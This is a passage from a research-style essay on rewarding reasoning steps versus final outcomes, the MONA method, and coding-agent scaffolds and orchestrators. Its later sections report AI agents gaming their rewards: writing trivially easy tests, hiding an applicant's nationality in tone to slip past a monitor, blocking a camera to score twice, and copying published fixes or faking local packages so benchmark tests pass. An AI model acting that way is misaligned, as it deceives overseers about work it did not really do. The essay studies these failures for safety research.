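A DSPy metric can check any step of a program, not just the final answer, because DSPy passes it a record of the run. Khattab and colleagues give an example metric that accepts an answer only if it also appears in one of the retrieved passages, and they encourage developers to write metrics like this. For the *Roma* program, a metric that required the director's name to appear in the search results would have rejected the guess.

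The reply is correct, but the main optimizer papers seldom use this option. The main experiments in Khattab et al., Opsahl-Ong et al., Agrawal et al. and Ziems et al. together cover 13 different tasks. On 11 of these, the metric scores only the final answer. Six of the 11 involve just one model call, so they have no separate steps to check.

One of the other two tasks is finding evidence about a claim. Its metric counts the relevant documents that the program found in all its searches, but doesn't score the notes it made along the way. In the last task, one module removes personal details from a user's request, an outside model answers the edited request, and another module writes the reply. The metric combines the quality of the reply with how much private information reached the outside model, so it directly scores what the first module did. Developers had a reason to check this step itself,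 because a leak does harm even if the reply is excellent. Benchmarks may not be typical of commercial programs, whose metrics are mostly private.

Developers can also put checks in the program. Singhvi and colleagues added two commands to DSPy, `Assert` and `Suggest`, which test a condition after a step. If the step fails the test, the model tries again with its failed output and an error message in the prompt. After too many failures, `Assert` stops the program, while `Suggest` logs a warning and continues. During tuning, the same tests can keep steps that fail them out of the saved examples.

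For multi-hop questions, Singhvi and colleagues required each search query to be shorter than 100 characters and different from earlier ones. The program found 6.5% to 7.9% more of the relevant passages, and the accuracy of its answers rose by 3.4% to 14.4%. Code can easily check that a query such as "Guillermo del Toro nationality" passes both rules, but the rules concern the form of a step and not its truth.

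*Optimas* (2025) describes a system that learns a separate reward function for each component and keeps it aligned with the performance of the whole pipeline. The system did better than other optimizers on five tasks. It scores each step by how much the step helps the final result, which isn't always the same as how well the step does its own task.

### Why the builders decompose

The papers on DSPy, GEPA and multi-module reinforcement learning don't cite Ought, and they don't give a safety reason for dividing programs into steps. Khattab and colleagues wanted to replace brittle hand-written prompts and get good results from small models. Ziems and colleagues come closest to Ought's reasons. They write that modules make a program easier to control and interpret, and that developers can test each one in isolation. They then train all the modules on the final score. Agrawal and colleagues mention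 safety training once, as a possible use for the harmful prompts that GEPA can find.

Khattab and colleagues cite *Language Model Cascades*, which thanks Stuhlmüller, so the two projects share some background. Both are also interested in readable steps, but for different purposes. Agrawal and colleagues value readable traces because a language model can learn more from them than from a bare score, not because people can supervise them.

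## Rewarding reasoning steps in training

DSPy's optimizers mostly score a whole run and give every step the same credit. Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning can also score steps separately, giving a reward for each piece of reasoning (a step reward) rather than only for the final answer (an outcome reward).

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example on which the two rewards disagree. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A model wrote, in essence:

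1. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks every day.
2. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. The final answer is 12.

The answer is right, so the outcome reward is 1. Under the researchers' step-labeling scheme, a person marks the first major mistake and every step from there on counts as incorrect, so the three steps get 1, 0 and 0. An outcome reward makes the model more likely to write all three lines again, including the one about two days in a day.

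### The first comparisons

Jonathan Uesato's team at DeepMind cited Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay seven months after it appeared. Uesato had contributed ideas to the essay. The team described their paper as the first experimental one to discuss the distinction between process and outcome. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. For the outcome-based version, they used a form of STaR, in which the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was then trained on those with the right final answer. At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one chosen with the help of a reward model. An outcome reward model is trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end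 in the right answer. A process reward model is trained on human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. The team collected 9,856 of these labels.

| Training | How the program chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
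| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome training came close to process training on final answers but did worse on the reasoning steps. It needed far less human labelling, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for the written solutions. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure, for example, would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

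Unexpectedly, the outcome reward models' scores agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the models' own training labels (77%), even though the models were trained only on whether final answers were right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. When they used an outcome reward model as the training signal instead of checking the answer directly, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this might not carry over to other fields. A wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, but where the training signal is a user's rating, manipulating the user may well raise it.

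Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found clearer evidence for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used MATH, a harder set of problems, and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps, about 80 times as many as the DeepMind team. Their reward model scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, and the system chose the solution with the highest score. With process supervision it solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision. Choosing carefully which solutions to label reduced the number of labels needed for the same performance.

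These were good results for process supervision, but they came from problems with known answers. Uesato's raters had a reference solution to consult while they judged each step. Like Ought's experiments at Elicit, the study doesn't show how well people can judge reasoning when nobody knows the correct answer.

### Sound steps and promising steps

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers looked for a way to get the labels from final answers. The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation. The program takes a solution up to step $t$, has a model finish it $n$ times, and counts how many of the finished answers $a_k$ match the correct answer $a^*$:

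$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*].$$

By the second step, Tyrion's solution already contains the number 12. Nearly every completion would end in 12, so the false statement would score close to 1. A sound step in a hard problem could score near 0 because the model doing the completions can't solve the rest of the problem.

The number therefore measures how promising a step is, while a person who reads the step judges whether it is sound. People call models trained on either kind of label "process reward models", but the difference matters for Ought's plan. A label computed from final answers requires a usable outcome and gives the model an outcome measure to game, both of which Ought wanted to avoid, so the plan only fits with rewarding steps because they look right to a person.

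Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of label at Alibaba, along with a third kind from a language model that judged each step much as a person would. In one test of the resulting reward models, each model chose the best of eight solutions, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer. In the other, ProcessBench, each model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

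| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers, best of eight | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses, so a developer who looked only at the best-of-eight column would pick the labels that were worst at teaching a model to find mistakes. The differences in that column are small, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, better than all three. On solutions like Tyrion's, with a right answer and a flawed step, a reward model trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

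Zhang and colleagues also examined reward models that other groups had released. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Their developers had wanted models that check steps, but tuned them on picking right answers and got models closer to answer checkers. Stuhlmüller and Byun had predicted this kind of shift for composed programs.

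The remedy was to keep only solutions where Monte Carlo estimation and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was. With that filter, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

Later work suggests that outcome labels can do better than this if the model has to reason before it judges. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out its thinking, label each step, and then predict whether the solution was right. The reward depended only on the final prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, the model reached 85.2 on ProcessBench. This is a stronger version of Uesato's surprising result. Checking the steps carefully turns out to be a good way to predict whether the answer is right. The method still needs problems with known answers, and it works only to the extent that bad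 steps lead to wrong answers.

### DeepSeek and the trouble with learned rewards

The best-known reasoning model of early 2025 used no step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. A simple program rewarded correct answers to maths problems and code that passed test cases. A second, equally weighted reward was for putting the reasoning between the proper markers, regardless of its content. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

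The team had tried process reward models and reported three problems:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. R1-Zero learned to try an approach, notice a problem and go back, and it isn't obvious whether the abandoned attempt should count as a bad step.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the reward model costs more computing power and complicates everything else.

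They still found such models useful for ranking finished answers. The third problem also applies to learned outcome rewards, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of reward for reasoning tasks. It later used learned rewards to make R1 more helpful, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues also had a motive that runs directly against Ought's. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and wanted it free to find better, "non-human-like" ones. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself they added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. They did this because people preferred reading the clearer steps, and did not mention oversight.

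Checking final answers doesn't help with proofs, where the reasoning itself must be judged. DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning later in 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to predict the grade and list the proof's faults. At first the reward covered only the grade and the format, so the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the faults. The team then trained a second model, on experts' ratings of these critiques, to check that the faults were real. The average quality of the critiques, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

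The verifier's grades then served as the reward for a model that wrote proofs. About a quarter of the reward depended on how honestly the model assessed its own proof. Human experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

This is better evidence for Ought's idea than the earlier studies, because the verifier had no reference solution and had to judge each proof by its reasoning. But mathematics is an easier case than a thirty-year forecast, since a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. The reward also went to whole proofs, not to individual steps. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human graders entirely, though the grading standard still came from people.

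*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process reward models, which learn to score reasoning steps, can still give high scores to wrong solutions that read well. It proposes averaging the step scores of the wrong solutions to each problem and subtracting that average from each of their scores, so that as a group they gain nothing from reading well. The step scores then rank solutions within limits that the final answer sets.

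### Steps that an agent takes

Correctness is even harder to define for an agent's action. An agent fixing a bug might open a file that turns out to be irrelevant but was a sensible place to look. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), summarizing earlier research, states that the correctness of a single action isn't clear-cut and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. For agents, then, a "process reward" tends to mean a score for how promising a step is.

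According to *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the prevailing methods for training agents either imitate successful runs or use reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome, and both supervise only the run as a whole. The paper introduces a benchmark in which people labelled how effective each step of a tool-using agent was. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proposes a way to build step scorers for agents and emphasizes using them while the agent runs.

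*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead has each building block of a program declare its input and output types, and uses ordinary code to check every step against that declaration. This requires no labeling and no learned judge that could be fooled. But like the assertions in DSPy, these checks mostly cover the form of a step.

### MONA: foresight from the overseer

Rewarding reasoning steps doesn't by itself remove the incentive that worried Ought. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with later rewards as well as its own. An agent rewarded at every step can therefore learn to make an early move whose only use is to make later rewards easier to get.

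Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tackled this at Google DeepMind with the approach that Byrnes had contrasted with Ought's. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes its reward now plus everything it expects later, up to the last step $T$:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\Big).$$

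The later rewards are $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$, and the factor $\gamma$ can make distant ones count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

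Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash and took two steps.

In the first, the agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. Agents given ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if every test of a prime-detecting function uses a prime, code that always answers "yes" passes. These agents earned high rewards, but their code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

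In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the "right" decision in the data, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as healthy and those of an English teacher with identical figures as precarious, and the monitor didn't detect this. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the agent's decisions under ordinary training but not under MONA. The MONA agent performed about as well as possible without that information.

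The third environment was a grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from a version of this experiment that the DeepMind team released. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

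In all three environments, the agents in both groups got the same rewards at each step. The only difference was whether later rewards were also credited to earlier actions.

The source of the approval matters just as much. In the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval for the first step. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out approval that depends on what happened after the action, including Monte Carlo step labels. Promising steps and sound steps can look the same in a table of results, even though rewarding one rather than the other determined whether this agent cheated.

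MONA keeps Ought's safety rationale because training doesn't optimize the early steps for their real consequences, so a plan that corrupts the later evaluation gets no reward for doing so. Developers don't have to write down a decomposition, since the steps can be units the task already has, such as single turns of a conversation. Uesato and colleagues had made a similar argument about an assistant that learns from users' ratings. If the reward is overall satisfaction, the assistant has an incentive to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still steer them, but training doesn't reward that steering for the higher ratings that follow.

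MONA gives up Ought's limit on hidden thinking inside a step. It also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, for example, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The designer has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer with human foresight would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Designers can let the agent look a few steps ahead, which in the grid environment tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to understand this tradeoff before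 developers had to make it, but they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still catch and patch most cheating.

Their overseers were also simple or, in the grid, close to perfect. Heath replaced the grid's near-perfect overseer with a learned one. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have had time to learn either the task or how to cheat.

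## Agents trained on task results

MONA changes how reinforcement learning rewards an agent. In 2023, it was unclear whether useful agents would need reinforcement learning. AutoGPT and similar agents were ordinary language models inside a program that repeatedly prompted them for the next step. Paul Christiano thought such agents were unusually safe and might become very capable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, expected developers to train agents on task results instead.

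### The 2023 dispute

Christiano based his argument on how these agents worked. They were built from language models that did tasks people understand and passed readable text to one another. AutoGPT pursued a goal by repeatedly taking steps that a person would have rated highly as ways of reaching it. Nobody had to turn the goal into a numerical score that the agent could game. Christiano thought such agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Better scaffolds would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive them.

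Habryka doubted that this described even the agents of the time. He said that AutoGPT didn't really work and that he knew of hardly any task on which giving subproblems to separate model calls worked better than a good prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments that require long-term planning. He thought the resulting agents would be hard to audit, and he considered this path among the worst ways for AI to develop.

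In his replies, Christiano made several forecasts that one can now check:

- End-to-end optimization would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents work, probably a smaller one than training on human ratings.
- The gaps between a model's snap answer, its answer after written reasoning and its answer with tools would keep growing.
- Models trained on task results would still use reasoning steps that at least look comprehensible, split tasks into pieces people understand, and use tools through human interfaces.
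- There was a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context, where each helper sees only its own part, would obviously improve performance about as much as chain of thought does.

Habryka guessed, without great confidence, that end-to-end optimization would become more common and make a big difference. He thought that if OpenAI wanted capable agents, it would mostly use reinforcement learning, and the scaffold wouldn't matter much. He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved. Christiano partly agreed with that. He expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because better models could answer them without it, but he thought it would stay important on harder ones.

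Another commenter took a position between the two, citing Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well with an elaborate scaffold. The commenter argued that because training is expensive, people would often use a complicated scaffold to do a task passably before anyone trained a model to do it well. The advantage of using scaffolds this way would probably shrink eventually, the commenter thought.

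### Agency from the scaffold

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who served on Ought's board, asked where an agent's goal-directed behaviour comes from. A scaffold can produce it by giving the model a written goal, which people can read and edit, then asking for plans and carrying them out. Finetuning can also produce it, if developers repeatedly select the versions of the model that succeed at a task. Cotton-Barratt found finetuning of this kind frightening, because by default nobody would really understand what goals the model had.

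He proposed that developers finetune models to give helpful, truthful answers to local questions, but not to be effective at getting things done in the world. He also worried that a long automated search for the scaffold that does best on one fixed task might select for goals that appear nowhere in the text. He saw a further problem with combining finetuning and scaffolding, because a model that has acquired goals through finetuning may have a reason to misrepresent its thoughts in the plans that people read.

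The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more optimistic about language agents. They described a reinforcement learning agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over instead. A language agent doesn't need such a reward, because a person can tell it in English to put the red brick on top. Similarly, an agent rewarded for opening chests may come to collect keys for their own sake, whereas a language model has already learned what keys are for.

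They started from an estimated 10% chance that misaligned advanced AI would lead to a catastrophe. They estimated that language agents would lower this to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how they translated words like "very substantially" into numbers. They also argued that the model inside such an agent would have trouble pursuing secret goals, since nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent and its weights don't change while the agent runs. But they conceded that investment would shift toward reinforcement learning if agents trained that way outperformed language agents.

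### The agent loop

*ReAct* (2022) introduced the loop that most of these agents use. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, meaning the task plus everything that has happened so far. The model may write a thought $\hat{a}_t$, which has no effect except to become part of the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

It may instead take an action $a_t$. The program carries out the action and adds the result, $o_t$, for the model to read at the next step:

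$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase, or finish with an answer. It did better than a model that acted without writing thoughts, and about as well as one that reasoned without looking anything up. Combining this loop of thoughts and actions with ordinary chain of thought worked best.

The early models learned the loop from worked examples in the prompt, which proved unreliable. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined why the method worked in AlfWorld, a text-based game about household chores. The model did well because the examples closely resembled the task, not because it alternated thoughts with actions or because of what the thoughts contained. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt its performance. This may partly explain why AutoGPT disappointed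 people, since they gave it tasks with no such examples to copy.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies coding agents by whether the user, the scaffold or the model controls the loop. The user controls it in Aider. In AutoCodeRover, the scaffold moves the model through its stages, much as Ought's recipes did. In OpenHands, the model decides what to do next.

### How training teaches the loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and the developers have hidden tests that a correct fix should pass. The model reads files, edits them, runs the code and eventually declares that it has finished. The training program then runs the tests and sets the reward $R$ to 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. A standard method changes the model's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

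$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t).$$

$a_t$ is what the model wrote at step $t$, including its thoughts, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability it gave that text. The baseline $b$ is the average reward over several attempts at the same task, so every step of an attempt gets the same credit or blame, as in the method that Ziems and colleagues adapted. Files and error messages are part of the context, but the sum excludes them because the model didn't write them.

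Over many tasks, the model learns when to open a file, rerun a test or abandon an approach, because training reinforces whatever habits make the hidden tests pass more often. The developers never specify these choices, so the decomposition comes from the trained weights, and the scaffold may need to do little more than run commands and return their output.

Habryka was right that developers would reward agents for outcomes, which is now one of the main training methods. Developers did not widely adopt Cotton-Barratt's proposed limit on finetuning.

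Christiano's forecast that training on task results would bring marginal benefit looks wrong, although the evidence for agents is indirect. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways, so a higher score doesn't show how much this training contributed. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose first version improved greatly at competition mathematics while training on final answers, but that task involved no tools. Reinforcement learning added only about 5 points when Ziems and colleagues applied it to small composed programs, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

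This training also brings back the problem of proxy rewards, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents would avoid. A user still tells the agent in English to fix the bug, but the model was trained with rewards for passing tests. Passing tests is a proxy for fixing bugs, just as the height of a brick's underside is a proxy for stacking.

### How much the scaffold adds

If a model learns to run the loop itself during training, the choice of scaffold should matter less. Coding agents are the best test of this, because researchers have run the same models in many scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software.

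*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 inside one scaffold raised the score by 24 points. The smaller spread for the later models fits Habryka's guess, but it isn't a clean test because the survey covers fewer scaffolds for those models and high scores leave less room for differences.

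The best-controlled comparison is *What Does a Harness Buy?* by Liu and Han (2026). They ran seven models in three scaffolds. One was mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and nothing else. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with special tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and software that condenses the conversation when it grows too long. Liu and Han also ran every model again with nothing changed, since an agent's score varies from run to run. They ran four of the models on a large set of about 445 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each combination solved, averaged where there were two runs:

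| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of less than half a point across the four models. On a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the agent. Changing the model reversed 26%.

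The choice of scaffold did matter with some models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the large set. A company that tested scaffolds with only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

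Strong models seem able to work around missing tools. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hardest set. But training can make a model dependent on the scaffold used in training. Liu and Han cite earlier research in which models finetuned on the transcripts of one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the untuned models' scores varied far less.

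*Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that some additions to a minimal scaffold help. Its system started with only a command line and automatically rewrote its own scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, new tools added 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) added 2.2. Rewriting the general instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points. The resulting system scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, below the roughly 74% that mini-SWE-agent's developers report, though the two scores may come from different models.

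The choice of scaffold affects token use much more than it affects accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways, which affects how much a person has to check. By Vats and Golev's classification, OpenHands submitted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs, and the other two scaffolds never did. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. A developer using Goose would lose less time to bad solutions that look finished, although Goose solved slightly fewer tasks.

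Long instructions also undermine one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assurances, which assumed that the model wouldn't know its answers were driving an agent. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, so the model would almost certainly know.

### Passing tests without fixing the bug

A simple calculation shows why training on results can encourage shortcuts. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the tests with probability $p$, attempts that take a shortcut pass with probability $q$, and a share $s$ of attempts take the shortcut. The average reward is $b = (1-s)p + sq$, so compared with that average, the two sorts of attempt earn

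$$q - b = (1-s)(q-p) \quad \text{(shortcut)}, \qquad p - b = -s(q-p) \quad \text{(honest)}.$$

Suppose honest attempts pass 30% of the time, shortcuts pass 90% of the time, and the model takes a shortcut once in 20 attempts. A shortcut then scores 0.57 above average and an honest attempt 0.03 below. Training makes shortcuts more common for as long as they pass more often than honest attempts. The effect is strongest on hard tasks, where $p$ is low. It is absent in agents that aren't trained on results, so Christiano had good reason to expect little reward hacking from the agents he had in mind.

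The agents developers have built do take shortcuts in tests. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the real fix is often online. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a harder benchmark. A leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so about a third of those successes depended on copying. Another team that repaired the same benchmark found that blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

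Blocking the internet didn't end the problem. Some agents that couldn't download a fix edited the stored copies of software packages the project relied on, or set up a local server that supplied a fake version. Neither change appeared in the code they submitted. Dan and colleagues now apply each agent's submitted changes to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there, so anything else the agent altered doesn't count.

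These figures come from tests of finished models and don't prove that training on results caused the behaviour. A sensible engineer might also look for an existing fix on an ordinary job, so some of the agents may simply have been thorough. The fake packages are harder to excuse. The rates also vary a lot. With the internet open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the project it was working on in 25 of 642 attempts, or about 4%. It solved 99.4% of the tasks under the stricter rules, so it had little need to do this.

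Outside benchmarks, OpenAI has published a number of cases in which its own agents misbehaved.

Christiano's forecast about timing therefore seems to have failed. Without internet access, the Qwen and DeepSeek models solved between 10 and 27 of the 45 hardest tasks, so agents were copying answers well before they could match an expert. He may have meant reward hacking serious enough to threaten human control, however, and copying a patch is far from that. His argument also concerned agents that developers don't optimize end to end, and it may well be correct about those. In the same discussion, he recommended that developers who do use reinforcement learning reward actions based on an overseer's judgement of them rather than their consequences. MONA later followed a similar rule, but training on test results rewards consequences.

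### Written reasoning and tools

Christiano's predictions about reasoning and tools held up better than Habryka's. Christiano bet that written reasoning would matter more and more, while Habryka expected models to do the same work internally. Training on results led the first version of DeepSeek's R1 to write out longer and better reasoning, at least on hard problems, and its large gains came from this.

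Tools have also become indispensable, since a coding agent can't inspect a large project or test a repair without them. Even with only a command line, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's comparison. As Christiano predicted, the agent was using an interface that people had designed for themselves. This counts in Christiano's favour but not against Habryka, who had said he had no strong opinion about tools.

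However, in one of their smaller tests, Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers and reran the model on the hardest tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. The test used only 45 tasks, so all of these changes could be due to chance. If they are real, some of the benefit of reasoning may come from working step by step with tools, which an agent does even when it writes no separate reasoning.

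Christiano's claim that the steps would still look comprehensible has also mostly held up. Agents leave a record of searches, edits and test runs that a programmer can follow, though training on results made the written reasoning of R1's first version harder to read. A readable record can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and neither man expected training to prevent that.

He gave decomposition with hidden context even odds, and this evidence doesn't settle the question. Liu and Han, like Vats and Golev, compared whole scaffolds, so neither study isolates what an agent gains by handing part of a task to a helper that can't see the rest.

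## Orchestrators and subagents

Many agents can now delegate as Christiano envisioned, by handing part of a job to a helper that can't see the rest. An orchestrator splits up the job, writes instructions for several subagents and merges their results. Each subagent starts with an empty context, so its only information about the job comes from the orchestrator's instructions and its own work. This resembles Ought's example of a person delegating to copies of herself, except that a subagent can run many searches or edit whole files before it answers.

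### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described one such system in detail. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Claude researches a question on the web roughly as follows:

1. The lead agent thinks about the question and saves its plan to a separate memory, since it could lose the plan if its context grows beyond 200,000 tokens.
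2. It starts several subagents, usually three to five at once. Each gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
3. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again and sends back a condensed report.
4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether it needs more subagents.
5. When it has enough, another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

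The model chooses how to decompose a task, but within rules that people wrote. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, so the developers added guidelines to the prompt. The guidelines call for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Willison's blog post about the system, *Anthropic*, quotes the developers' instruction to the lead agent to start subagents in parallel, typically three, unless the query is straightforward.

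Anthropic splits the work for performance reasons. Research is unpredictable, so a fixed sequence of steps won't work, and it can involve more reading than fits in one context. A subagent can read a lot and pass on only what matters. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, such as a score rising from 40% to 76%. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

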